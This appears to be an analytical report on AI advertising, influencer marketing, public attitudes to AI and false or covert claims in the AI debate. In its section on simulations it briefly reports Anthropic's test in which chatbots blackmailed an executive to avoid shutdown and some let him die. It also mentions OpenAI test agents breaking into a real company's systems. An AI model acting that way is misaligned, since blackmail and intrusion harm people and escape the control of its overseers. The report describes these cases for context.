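Google's figures cover ads for its AI products, but Meta's and Microsoft's may include ads for other things. The five companies spent two thirds of their 2025 total in less than a third of the year. Their spending may have slowed afterwards, because this period included the Super Bowl, the American football final. A 30-second ad slot during the game cost about $8 million on average, according to *OpenAI, Google, Amazon, and Meta Made AI the Star of Super Bowl* (Jungco, 2026).

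Advertisers expected more than 120 million people to watch the 2026 Super Bowl (Anderson, 2026, *Many 2026 Super Bowl ads share a common theme*). iSpot counted 15 of the game's 66 ads as either promoting AI companies or made with AI, according to Marketing Brew's *About that AI Bowl* (2026).

Most of the AI companies' ads showed ordinary tasks and avoided the argument about AI's dangers. Google's showed a mother and son using its tools to imagine their new house. Amazon's joked about people's fears by having the actor Chris Hemsworth imagine ways its Alexa+ assistant could hurt him (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertising, mocking OpenAI's plans to put ads in ChatGPT. OpenAI's marketing chief called Anthropic's ads "funny" but "untrue".

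Anthropic's message gives people who already use a chatbot a reason to switch, but gives people who have never wanted one little reason to start. An ad like this could win Anthropic many customers without increasing the number of people who use AI.

Spending on online advertising is larger but harder to attribute to AI companies. Brands spent $1.3 billion on digital ads for AI-related products and features in the first five months of 2026, up 48% from the year before, according to Sensor Tower data in Marketing Brew (2026). The total includes spending by health and finance companies whose ads mention an AI feature.

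### Creators paid to promote chatbots

The largest AI companies pay creators far more than the $5,000 per video that SM4 offered on behalf of Build American AI. Entrepreneur's *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000* quotes the head of an agency that arranges such deals as saying that some big companies have so much money that "they don't care to negotiate". A Microsoft executive told Fortune (2025) that influencers were better value than traditional media for promoting the company's Copilot assistant, but gave no figures.

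AI and software companies still spend a small part of their marketing budgets on influencers. Ramp's *AI companies are using influencers to market like consumer brands*, based on the financial technology company's data on business spending, puts the share at 2.4% of advertising and marketing spending, compared with an average of 1.5% across all businesses.

On Instagram, sponsored posts with a ChatGPT partner hashtag rose from 61 in June 2026 to 122 in July and 141 in August, according to HypeAuditor figures in 24matins' *OpenAI mise sur les influenceurs pour promouvoir ChatGPT* (2026). The count excludes paid posts without the hashtag, and some of the rise could come from better labelling.

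Many of the creators post about subjects such as fitness, travel and parenting. One campaign showed a parent using ChatGPT to help children with maths. A creator who had worked with OpenAI said that her followers already used ChatGPT, so the aim was to make them choose it over its rivals.

### Hidden ads for AI study apps

Some smaller companies promote AI products through videos that look like advice from ordinary students. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that thousands of videos on TikTok and, to a lesser extent, Instagram praised AI study apps without disclosing that they were paid promotions. It identified dozens of accounts promoting one of these apps, Jenni AI, and none of the Jenni videos it reviewed disclosed the payment. Some accounts hinted at a connection in their profiles, with phrases such as "Building w/ Jenni", but more than a third didn't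 mention the app there.

The campaign recruited young creators, including at least one who appeared to be in high school, and promised them cash bonuses for videos that went viral. One account posted more than 100 variations of the same advice. It warned students that an Oxford comma or an em dash would now get them expelled for using ChatGPT, and told them to use "a proper ai" such as Jenni instead.

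Mindgrasp, the company behind Jenni, also ran accounts that posted staged arguments in which actors and employees played students and teachers. One of them, @myangryprofessor, received over 8 million views across more than 150 posts. An advertising lawyer who reviewed the Jenni accounts for Indicator said the campaign probably broke the platforms' policies and the FTC's rules on endorsements, which do apply when the message sells a product.

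These videos sell one AI product by making another seem dangerous. A student who believes them might download Jenni and also become more worried about AI at university. View counts don't show how many students had either response.

### Making people aware of a product

The simplest way for an ad to increase use is to tell people that a product exists. Ramp found that businesses' choice of AI supplier largely followed how well known each brand was among consumers. OpenAI led from 2023 to the end of 2025, and then more first-time buyers began to choose Anthropic.

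Ramp credits this shift partly to Anthropic's effort to reach non-technical customers, including its Super Bowl ad, and partly to the publicity from its dispute with the Pentagon. But Ramp first reported the shift in January, before the ad aired in February, so the ad can't have started it, though it may have sped it up.

Claude's share of the US market for AI assistants also rose from 5% in December to almost 14% in May, according to Sensor Tower. The effect of Anthropic's advertising during those months is again hard to isolate, because the company also launched new products and appeared in the news.

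Awareness probably matters less for ChatGPT, which reached 1 billion monthly users in May 2026, than for an app few people have heard of. OpenAI seems to be looking for places where it can still gain users. In early 2026 it showed a larger share of its ChatGPT ads in the Midwest, the Mountain West and the South, according to Marketing Brew (2026). Comparing sign-ups there with those in California wouldn't show the ads' effect, because OpenAI didn't choose the regions at random.

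### Popularity and the fear of falling behind

Ads can also suggest that everyone else already uses AI. In experiments by Bursztyn and colleagues, parents would pay more for a teenager's AI subscription if more of the other teenagers used AI. Parents might take popularity as a sign of quality, or fear that their own child will be left behind.

Follow-up experiments in the working paper *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* favour the second explanation. Information about other teenagers' use of AI barely changed parents' beliefs about its quality or their support for banning it in schools. The paper concludes that parents responded to social pressure, but it relies mainly on ruling out other explanations. The result may also not apply to a chatbot that parents use to plan holidays, because they may feel more competitive about their children's schooling.

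This study is the closest test of whether fear of falling behind increases demand for AI, but it didn't involve advertising. Parents considered exact figures for other teenagers' use, whereas an ad usually shows one or two satisfied customers. Hundreds of videos from apparently unconnected students could give a stronger impression of popularity. If so, hiding the payment would matter a great deal, because a viewer who knew one company had paid for all the videos would learn little from them about what other students use.

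Evidence from workplaces supports the same conclusion but is easier to explain in other ways. LeadDev describes research on how software engineers at one company adopted AI coding tools. If more than a quarter of the colleagues who reviewed an engineer's work had recently used GitHub's Copilot CLI, the engineer's odds of trying it were 54% higher. If the engineer's manager had used it, the odds were 82% higher. For someone who otherwise had a 10% chance of trying the tool, these increases would raise the chance to about 15% and 17%, respectively.

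Colleagues may have influenced each other, but they may also have worked on projects that suited the tool, or had the same instructions from managers. In *Gaps in Generative AI Adoption*, Incekara-Hafalir and Li (2025) registered an experiment that avoids this problem. It gives some people information intended to correct their beliefs about others' attitudes to AI, then measures what they would pay for an AI tool.

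### Whether trying AI changes opinions

Promotion might also affect opinion indirectly, by getting people to try a product that they then come to like. The best test of this is Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia's *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024). In July 2023, the researchers recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts and gave them three tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to.

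Participants encouraged to use ChatGPT were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to say that AI would benefit people like them and that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. The reassuring articles in earlier experiments didn't clearly reduce support for regulation. Briefly trying ChatGPT may therefore reduce that support more than reading a reassuring article does, although the experiments differed in country, date and questions.

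The trial had no overall effect on people's fear of losing their jobs. Among women, 7% of the ChatGPT group and 13% of the other group feared losing their job to someone with better technological skills, while among men the shares were 10% and 8%. People who had used ChatGPT also became more supportive of government retraining programmes. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these people expected to benefit from AI themselves but thought others might need help.

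Everyone in the experiment already had a ChatGPT account, so the results can't show how committed non-users would react. However, 23% said they never used their account and only 30% used it at least once a week, so most were not enthusiasts. The researchers also asked for opinions straight after the tasks, when people may still have been pleased to have had help with a tedious job. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) acknowledges that people's fear for their own jobs may rise as AI becomes more powerful and more common at work.

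A smaller experiment suggests that the benefits of trying an AI product don't extend far beyond it. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) studied 220 people in April 2023, when many had never used a chatbot. A short conversation with one made people less afraid of it and of AI in familiar areas such as medicine. It didn't make them less afraid of more speculative uses or more hopeful about what AI could do for society. If the two groups were equal in size, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed smaller changes.

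*The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) tested four AI tools on an experimental social platform. None clearly changed participants' answers to a question about AI's effect on online discussion. None of these three experiments tested a training course, which might affect opinions differently by teaching people about AI's mistakes as well as its uses.

Even if trying an AI product wins people over, an ad campaign would have to get many people to try one to noticeably affect national opinion. If a campaign persuaded an extra 1% of adults to try ChatGPT and each trial had an 8-point effect, national opinion would move by 0.08 points.

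### Why worry can grow along with use

Users are also more favourable to AI in surveys, as they were in the British experiment. For *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024. After adjusting for differences such as education, sex and trust in science, they found that people who had used a tool such as ChatGPT supported further AI development more than non-users did, by 0.86 points on a seven-point scale. Users were almost as concerned as non-users about specific dangers, including scams and faked election material, scoring only 0.26 points lower.

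Using AI may have made these people more positive about it, but people who already liked AI were probably also more likely to try it. A third factor could explain both their use of AI and their positive views. For example, someone who writes a lot at work may have more reason to use a chatbot and more to gain from it.

*Changes in public perception of AI in healthcare after exposure to ChatGPT* surveyed the same group of about 5,900 people twice. Those who had used ChatGPT were more likely to go from being undecided about AI in healthcare to seeing benefits in it, even though scepticism grew overall. Knowing people's earlier views makes this better evidence than a single survey, but those who chose to use ChatGPT may have been warming to AI anyway.

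National worry about AI hasn't fallen since 2024, although the share of American adults who use chatbots has grown from about a third to about half. This can happen even if users are less worried than non-users. Suppose that in the first year a third of adults use chatbots, and 40% of users and 56% of non-users are mainly concerned. The national figure is then about 51%. If half of adults are users two years later, and concern has risen to 46% among users and 58% among non-users, the national figure is 52%. The growth in users doesn't lower the national figure because both groups have become more worried.

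News about job losses or accidents could cause a rise like this and cancel out any reassurance people get from trying AI. Newer users may also differ from earlier ones. Someone who starts using a chatbot because an employer expects it has less reason to feel positive than someone who starts out of curiosity.

### Whether the backlash reduces use

The media monitoring company Meltwater found that nearly 50% of the mentions it analysed of AI ads at the Super Bowl were negative, a far higher share than for the game's ads in general. Some people described the AI ads as a sign of declining creative effort.

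AI featured in nearly a quarter of the Super Bowl ads that iSpot counted, but the AI ads accounted for only 6% of all mentions of Super Bowl ads. Indifference may have been a bigger problem for the advertisers than anger. For both ChatGPT and Claude, PeakMetrics found that about 15% of mentions on X were positive and 3.5% were negative. The analyses of ads and chatbots measured different conversations, and people who mock an AI company's ad may still like its chatbot.

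In August 2026 OpenAI took a group of creators to a luxury resort in New York's Hudson Valley to show them its work tools, as Marketing-Interactive's *OpenAI's first-ever influencer brand trip sparks backlash* reports. Followers attacked some of the creators over AI's environmental impact and questioned their independence from OpenAI. 24matins, citing TechCrunch, reports that at least one creator seems to have deleted a video about the trip. This is evidence that the backlash can harm creators, who may want more money for such work in future. There were still more sponsored posts in August than in July, although creators may have agreed to many of them before the trip.

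Hostility to the ads does not appear to have reduced the use of AI overall. ChatGPT reached one billion monthly users three months after the Super Bowl. Its share of the AI assistant market fell below 50% in March and to 46% in May, but Google's Gemini had 28% by then and Claude was gaining users in the United States. Google and Anthropic had also advertised at the Super Bowl, so a general dislike of AI ads is a poor explanation for ChatGPT's loss of share.

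Use might have grown faster without the backlash. To find out, a company could run its ads in some randomly chosen cities and not in others, then compare sign-ups and opinions of the brand. Counts of angry comments can't measure either one, because the people who comment on an ad are a small and unusually motivated part of its audience.

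## False, misleading and covert claims in the AI debate

AI companies and their critics regularly accuse each other of spreading misinformation. The accusation can mean that a statement is false, that someone presented a true finding in a misleading way, that someone hid who was behind a message, or that many experts reject a forecast.

| Problem | Example | What could put it right |
| --- | --- | --- |
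| False statement | One ChatGPT query uses 17 gallons of water | The correct figure |
| True finding told misleadingly | "AI tried to kill an executive", said of a simulation | The missing context |
| Hidden source | Accounts run from China pose as ordinary Americans | The name of whoever runs them |
| Disputed forecast | AI will cause human extinction, or AI could never do so | More evidence, and perhaps only time |

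A false statement can simply be corrected. Correcting a misleading account of a true finding is harder, because the person giving it can defend every word. Exposing a hidden sponsor gives readers a reason to be suspicious, but it doesn't tell them whether the message is true. Electricity prices, for example, may be rising even if someone is secretly paying people to complain about them.

A critic who calls a disputed forecast misinformation assumes that it is wrong, but experts disagree about that. The same applies to forecasts that AI will be harmless. Many factual claims about forecasts can be checked, however. For example, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026, he wrote on X that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post got over 100 million views in a day, according to the newsletter Obsolete, whose author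 is a critic of OpenAI. Nobody can yet test whether AI could kill everyone that soon, but interviews or a survey could test whether AI developers believe it.

A campaigner who says most experts expect AI to cause human extinction misstates expert opinion, as does a lobbyist who says no serious expert fears it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to humanity. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would eventually cause human extinction or something similarly severe. These findings are compatible, because a danger can be unlikely and distant and still be worth worrying about.

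### Figures for water and electricity

Estimates of how much water a chatbot uses differ by a factor of about 200,000.

| Source of the figure | Water per query or short email |
| --- | --- |
| Viral claim | 17 gallons (about 64 litres) |
| *Washington Post* with the University of California, Riverside | 519 ml |
| Earlier estimate for an older model | About 10–50 ml |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | 0.32 ml |

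Altman told The Indian Express that the 17-gallon claim has "no connection to reality" (Business Today, 2026). It is more than 120 times even the *Washington Post* figure.

That figure became the popular claim that writing an email with AI uses a bottle of water. Masley, in *I might have found the specific way*, traces the claim to an estimate that one GPT-4 query would use 140 watt-hours of electricity, 35 times the 4 watt-hours assumed for the older GPT-3. Data centres and many of the power stations that supply them use water for cooling, so multiplying the electricity estimate by 35 multiplies the water estimate by roughly as much. If 140 watt-hours is far too high, the water estimate is too.

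Fortune added another mistake when it repeated the claim. It reported that if one in ten US residents, "16 million people", had ChatGPT write an email every week, this would use more than 435 million litres of water a year. The total is about right for 16 million people, but 16 million is fewer than one in twenty US residents.

Altman's figure is also hard to check because it comes from a company with an interest in reporting a low number. In 2025 Google gave a similar figure, 0.26 ml for a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant, but left out the water used to generate electricity. An ordinary query therefore probably uses far less than a bottle of water, though how much less depends on which uses of water are counted.

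The best-documented error is in Karen Hao's bestselling book *Empire of AI*, which said that a data centre Google proposed near Santiago, Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the local population. Hao (2025) explains that a government document gave residential water use in litres when the figures were in cubic metres (1,000 litres each). With the right unit, the data centre would need roughly as much water as the residents, which is still a lot for one building.

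After a reader, Andy Masley, questioned the number, Hao investigated, published the correction and thanked him. Masley runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, according to Undark (2025). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and its donors fund much of the work on AI safety. Masley's role in the correction shows that not everyone who worries about advanced AI wants every complaint about AI to succeed. In an interview, Bateman and Masley (2026) discuss his broader argument that data centres don't use especially large amounts of resources.

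Altman has erred in the other direction. He said, warning that he was quoting from memory, that growing one California almond takes as much water as 38,000 ChatGPT queries. The Free Press Journal divided an estimate of 3.56 litres per almond by Altman's own figure of 0.32 ml per query and got about 11,000 queries. Media Bias Fact Check's *Does one California almond use as much water as 38,000 ChatGPT queries?* (2026) rates the claim "mostly false" and puts the likely number between 1,000 and 10,000.

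He was less careful when he called concern about water "totally fake", arguing that data centres no longer cool by evaporation. Even where that is true, power stations still use water. Averages per query are also a poor guide to the effect on a particular place. The Guardian found that most new American AI data centres will stand on drought-hit land, according to a headline in The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*. A town short of water can reasonably object to a data centre even if each query uses very little.

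### Simulations and sales claims

Stories about dangerous AI behaviour often begin with a test. In 2023 Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force colonel, told a conference about a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone killed its operator for interfering with its mission. News outlets around the world repeated the story. Hamilton then said he had misspoken. The Air Force had never run such a simulation, and the story was a thought experiment.

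Anthropic did run a blackmail test, but it was set in an invented company. Researchers let chatbots read and send the company's emails. From these, the chatbots learned that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair, and many threatened to reveal the affair. In a more extreme version, many chatbots cancelled an emergency alert when given the chance, leaving the executive to die. Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. Drew Spartz's "murder" title had a basis in the research, but someone who saw only the title could easily think an AI system had tried to kill a real person.

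People can now also make the opposite mistake of dismissing a real incident as another laboratory exercise. Obsolete describes OpenAI agents that began in a test but broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face.

Regulators can police exaggerated claims about AI's benefits more easily when the claims help to sell a product. DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the Federal Trade Commission alleged that it had never tested whether its AI performed as well as a human lawyer. No regulator checks claims in political ads that AI will cure diseases or create millions of jobs, partly because such claims are forecasts.

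### China-linked accounts and the data centre debate

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of banned ChatGPT accounts and concluded that both probably originated in China.

OpenAI called the first group's work the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign. The users wrote prompts in Chinese asking for short English comments that blamed data centres and AI for rising electricity bills. They also asked for comic strips about a grid operator's capacity auctions, which pay power suppliers to be available when demand is high. Accounts on X, probably fake, posted the results beside links to genuine news stories. OpenAI thinks the users worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

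The case shows why hiding a source is different from making a false statement. The comments drew on a real newspaper report and made an argument many Americans sincerely accept. They were deceptive because the people who wrote them pretended to be American.

The same users had more ambitious plans for Facebook. In a work report they gave ChatGPT to edit, they discussed building believable personas around everyday life, testing topics and formats, and combining ordinary posts with paid ads. OpenAI doesn't report that they bought any ads about data centres.

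The second group, which OpenAI called "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons criticising US trade and technology policy. The users asked for cartoons showing President Trump but never China's leader, Xi Jinping. OpenAI linked the users to a network of X accounts whose supposed owners complained that their ChatGPT data had been stolen. OpenAI calls these complaints "entirely false". The accounts were new and had few or no followers, and X appears to have suspended them all on its own initiative.

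Neither campaign seems to have reached many people. OpenAI rated Tech and Tariffs in Category One, the lowest level of the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation has spread. Activity in this category stays on one platform and doesn't spread to wider audiences. Most of the group's posts got little or no visible response. For Data Center Bandwagon, OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond its own activity". Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) also describes the campaigns as apparently ineffective.

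OpenAI has a large stake in this subject because it needs data centres, one of the campaigns attacked it by name, and it would benefit if people saw opposition to data centres as foreign propaganda. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) notes that the announcement echoed recent rhetoric from others in the technology industry. Outsiders can't fully check the attribution because only OpenAI can see the accounts' prompts. OpenAI's finding of little impact is more believable than the same finding from a neutral party with the same data, because a bigger effect would have suited the company better.

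Others left out that finding when they retold the story. A commentary from AEI, a conservative think tank, called China an "extraordinarily influential force" in the data centre debate and cited OpenAI's report as evidence. The report's finding is true, but the commentary presents it misleadingly. A few unread posts on X can't explain the local opposition that had already blocked or delayed dozens of data centre projects in 2025, worth more than $150 billion in potential investment, according to figures in The Next Web (2026).

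However, OpenAI can only find operations that use its own products. It had earlier reported that a Chinese strategy for such operations favours Chinese models run on operators' own computers, where no American company can watch them. The two failed campaigns are therefore weak evidence about campaigns that OpenAI couldn't see.

### The Wire by Acutus

The clearest American case of a hidden source is The Wire by Acutus, a news site that launched on 29 December 2025 and published 94 articles in less than four months. It had no bylines or named editors and called its work "independent reporting". Johnston concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that AI had written nearly all of the site's content.

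"Michael Chen", supposedly a reporter for the site Acutus, emailed Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Chen offered only a written interview. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, then began investigating and found no trace of such a reporter. He ran the site's articles through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text. It classified 69% as fully AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated and three articles as human-written.

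The website's own code was stronger evidence than the detectors, which can be wrong. It included a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a box for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. Records open to any visitor showed that the articles were barely edited. The editor typically took 44 seconds to deal with all the problems an automated reviewer had raised, then published the article 10 seconds later. The automated reviewer had marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision.

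Real people answered the fake reporter, including a Harvard professor who wrote on LinkedIn that he was pleased to have shared his thoughts with Acutus. In February Chen had also approached the campaign group PauseAI about an article on "escalating anti-AI radicalism", according to the group's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*. Another article targeted John Sherman, a campaigner who had said on a podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood AI's risks. Acutus threatened his income by listing his video company's clients and saying it had asked them whether they would keep working with him.

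About 15% of the Acutus articles covered AI, and these tended to criticise Anthropic and state regulation. The evidence about who paid for them has several gaps. Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had promoted Acutus articles and appeared in one as an expert. Novus's listed clients include Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. Johnston inferred from these links that "OpenAI's super PAC" might be funding the site.

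In its reply, Leading the Future confirmed part of the link, saying that an outside vendor had used Acutus without its knowledge and that it had ended the vendor's contract. This doesn't show that the network's leaders ordered the articles or that OpenAI had any part in them. PauseAI went further than the evidence when it wrote that the trail of ownership "appears to lead back to OpenAI".

The articles had almost no readers. Johnston found only four posts on X linking to the site, and Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) calls it "a dismal failure" that had published nothing new since the exposure. The site's operators had also included files inviting chatbots' web crawlers to read it. Chatbots could therefore have repeated Acutus articles to people who never visited the site, but nobody has shown that this happened.

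### The charge that AI safety groups spread unfounded fear

David Sacks, a technology investor who was then President Trump's AI adviser, argued in November 2025 that Americans distrust AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had paid to frighten them. The evidence, as Roytburg (2025) describes it in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, came from the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk and estimated that a few donors linked to effective altruism had given more than $1 billion to study or reduce it. Sacks added that 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States, and blamed "propaganda money" for the gap.

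Open Philanthropy, the largest donor on Weiss-Blatt's map, replied that it supports technological progress and that leaders across the political spectrum share its concern about AI's risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, said the groups were "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks claimed. He also said that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the donors' main concerns.

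Sacks is right that a small group of donors pays for much of this work and that warnings make people more worried. But the donors behind the $1 billion mostly funded research and efforts to persuade experts and officials, not advertising. The comparison with China is also weak evidence, because the two countries differ in many other ways, including politics and media. *Memes > Doom* found that videos about existential risk got only about 2% of views.

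The argument would be stronger if it were based on 2023, when concern jumped in Pew's surveys and extinction warnings first received wide coverage. But 2023 was also the first year ChatGPT was widely available, so the timing fits both explanations.

The accusation became more serious after an attack on Altman's home in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. Prosecutors allege that a 20-year-old man threw a firebomb at the house and then tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. The suspect was carrying a document that referred to humanity's "impending extinction" by AI, according to the federal complaint described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026).

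Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, told "doomers" to look at "what they have helped incite". According to NonZero Newsletter, he also called the attack the "logical outcome" of the ideas in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said such ideas "do have consequences". Weiss-Blatt read the suspect's online posts and concluded that talk of existential risk had radicalised him over a long period.

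PauseAI said the suspect had no role in the group. Fortune (2026) reported that he had joined its forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence, although moderators flagged one as "ambiguous". Others replied that the industry had used the same language. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a 2015 post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

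Some people who share the suspect's fears conceded part of the point. Zvi wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that a very few people worried about AI come close to crossing the line and need to change how they talk. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, said the movement was not to blame but should actively prevent radicalisation. A commentary in Tech Policy Press compares the danger with that of the Unabomber, who justified his long bombing campaign as necessary to stop modern technology.

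The suspect's document is good evidence that fear of extinction shaped how he explained himself, but it can't show what he would have done without that fear. Details about his mental health also came up at a July hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found no clear trend of AI-related violence at the time. Princeton's Bridging Divides Initiative counted at least six threats or acts of harassment against local officials over AI or data centres in a year. Anger about AI can turn violent without any forecast of extinction. Days before the San Francisco attack, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre, and a note there read "No data centers".

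Even an accurate warning about a deadly danger might provoke someone to violence, so a warning's potential to inspire violence doesn't show that it is unfounded. The risk of violence is a reason to choose words carefully and condemn violence, but it has no bearing on how likely extinction is.

### The charge against industry-backed groups

Critics of the AI industry similarly accuse it of funding fake voices. Taylor Lorenz and Johnston connected Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts, "Doomers are dumb", which mocked critics of AI, and "John Doomer", which posed as a critic.

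Two weeks before the attack on Altman's home, the John Doomer account replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". Other posts claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than 12 months away. People associated with Leading the Future blamed this kind of language for the attack. If the account was meant to make AI safety advocates look dangerous, it misrepresented them as well as hiding who was behind it.

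Build American AI later admitted that an outside vendor was behind multiple anonymous accounts that Lorenz and The Midas Project had exposed, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. The admission confirms that someone paid by the group ran fake accounts, but it doesn't show who approved the posts. The Tech Oversight Project told its readers that Leading the Future had funded "false-flag calls for violence", which implies that the super PAC planned what the vendor did.

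The project also reports that almost nobody shared the accounts' posts except people linked to Leading the Future. This suggests that their audience was small, as with Acutus, though one post can matter if a journalist or a member of Congress takes it as typical of the other side.

OpenAI's connection to Build American AI is still in dispute. In May 2026 Nathan Leamer, who runs it, told Transformer by text that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". OpenAI and Leading the Future denied that the company had given any money. Leamer may have counted Greg Brockman's personal donation to Leading the Future as OpenAI's. If so, the mistake supports critics who argue that people in Washington don't distinguish between the two.

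Most documented cases of fake accounts and fake reporters come from the industry side. This may partly be because the investigators include The Midas Project and other critics of AI companies, while no equally determined group seems to be searching for fake accounts that exaggerate AI's dangers. Even so, Leading the Future and Build American AI have each admitted that a vendor used such methods, and those admissions are better evidence than either side's accusations.

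### How much false posts and corrections change beliefs

Most research on false claims concerns elections and health, and it suggests that a few people see most of the false claims. For *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Grinberg and colleagues (2019) matched Twitter accounts to more than 16,000 registered voters. They found that 1% of these voters accounted for 80% of the sample's exposures to fake news sources.

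Foreign propaganda reached a similarly narrow audience. Eady and colleagues (2023) combined surveys of about 1,500 Americans with data on posts from Russian government-backed accounts that appeared in their Twitter feeds before the 2016 election. Again, 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and these users were mainly strong Republicans. Seeing more of the posts was not meaningfully related to changes in attitudes or voting. The study didn't assign exposure at random, but its results give little reason to expect much effect from the smaller Chinese campaigns that OpenAI found.

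True stories told misleadingly can have more influence than false ones because many more people see them. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) combined survey experiments with viewing data to estimate how Facebook posts affected Americans' willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false reduced willingness among those who saw them, but unflagged posts that raised doubts about vaccines had 46 times as much effect in total. One of the most viewed unflagged posts was a newspaper's accurate report that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after being vaccinated, but the report didn't establish that the vaccine caused the death.

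If AI follows the same pattern, a popular video that shows a real laboratory test without its context could matter more than a false claim on an obscure site. The same could be true of a company's ad that presents a real medical breakthrough as typical of what AI does.

Corrections work fairly well when people read them. *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (Porter and Wood, 2021) tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Seeing a false claim raised belief in it by less than 0.07 points on a five-point scale, while a fact-check lowered belief by at least 0.59. Most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. In ordinary life, though, many people who see a false claim never see the correction.

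The effects were shorter-lived in other experiments. Carey and colleagues (2022) found that fact-checks about COVID-19 reduced false beliefs in the United States, Britain and Canada, but that the improvement had faded when they questioned the same people again. People kept hearing new claims about the virus, which may explain part of the difference.

People can also accept a correction without changing their other opinions. When Nyhan and colleagues (2020) showed people corrections of false statements by Donald Trump, participants' factual beliefs became more accurate, but their views of Trump did not become less favourable.

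Clayton and colleagues (2020) found that a "Rated false" label on a particular headline reduced belief in it more than a general warning about misleading articles did. The general warning also made people slightly less likely to believe true headlines. Similarly, an AI company that repeatedly warns the public about foreign propaganda about data centres could make people doubt residents' genuine complaints.

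None of these experiments tested claims about AI, and there seems to be no published trial of correcting a claim such as that AI uses a bottle of water per email. Such a correction would probably lower people's estimates of AI's water use, at least for a while, because few people have a political reason to defend a particular number. It would probably change their views of a nearby data centre much less, since many opponents care more about electricity bills and noise.

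## Why the effects are hard to measure

A campaign can see within hours how many views its video has had. Finding out whether the video changed anyone's mind takes weeks and a well-designed experiment, so most campaigns judge their work by the figures the platform reports.

### From views to action

A view may last only a second or two. Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips about AI safety on TikTok, gave figures for one with 1.4 million views. About 217,000 people (15.5%) watched it to the end, and about 11,000 (0.8%) then followed the account. Some of those new followers probably agreed with the clip before they saw it.

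Researchers can ask people which ads they remember, but people forget many of the ads they see. To avoid relying on memory, *Persuasiveness of Political Advertising* used browser tracking to record the political ads that appeared on people's Facebook pages during the 2021 Dutch election, and surveyed the same people four times. The method worked only for Facebook on desktop computers, but people mostly watch short videos on phones.

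People are also poor judges of whether a message changed their opinion. In Wilson's pilot, 21% of participants said they were "much more concerned" about catastrophic risks from AI. Some of them may have been very concerned already and chosen that answer to show it.

Even reports of simple actions can be wrong. Chmel and colleagues checked their participants against voting records and found that 28% had said they voted in the 2024 election but had not.

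### The price of a viewer-minute

Donors who fund AI safety videos want to know which channels give them the most for their money. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed a formula:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment) ÷ cost

The first three terms give the total minutes people spent watching. If a creator didn't supply viewing data, Abramovitch and Chen assumed that people watched 33% of each video. The other three are scores that Abramovitch chose:

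- Audience quality is how much it matters to reach these viewers, where an average person anywhere in the world scores 1.
- Fidelity is how well a minute of the video conveys its message, compared with a minute by Robert Miles, who has made YouTube videos about AI safety for about ten years.
- Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and is highest when the message is exactly what the person doing the scoring wants viewers to hear.

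The row for Miles works out like this:

| Step | Value |
| --- | --- |
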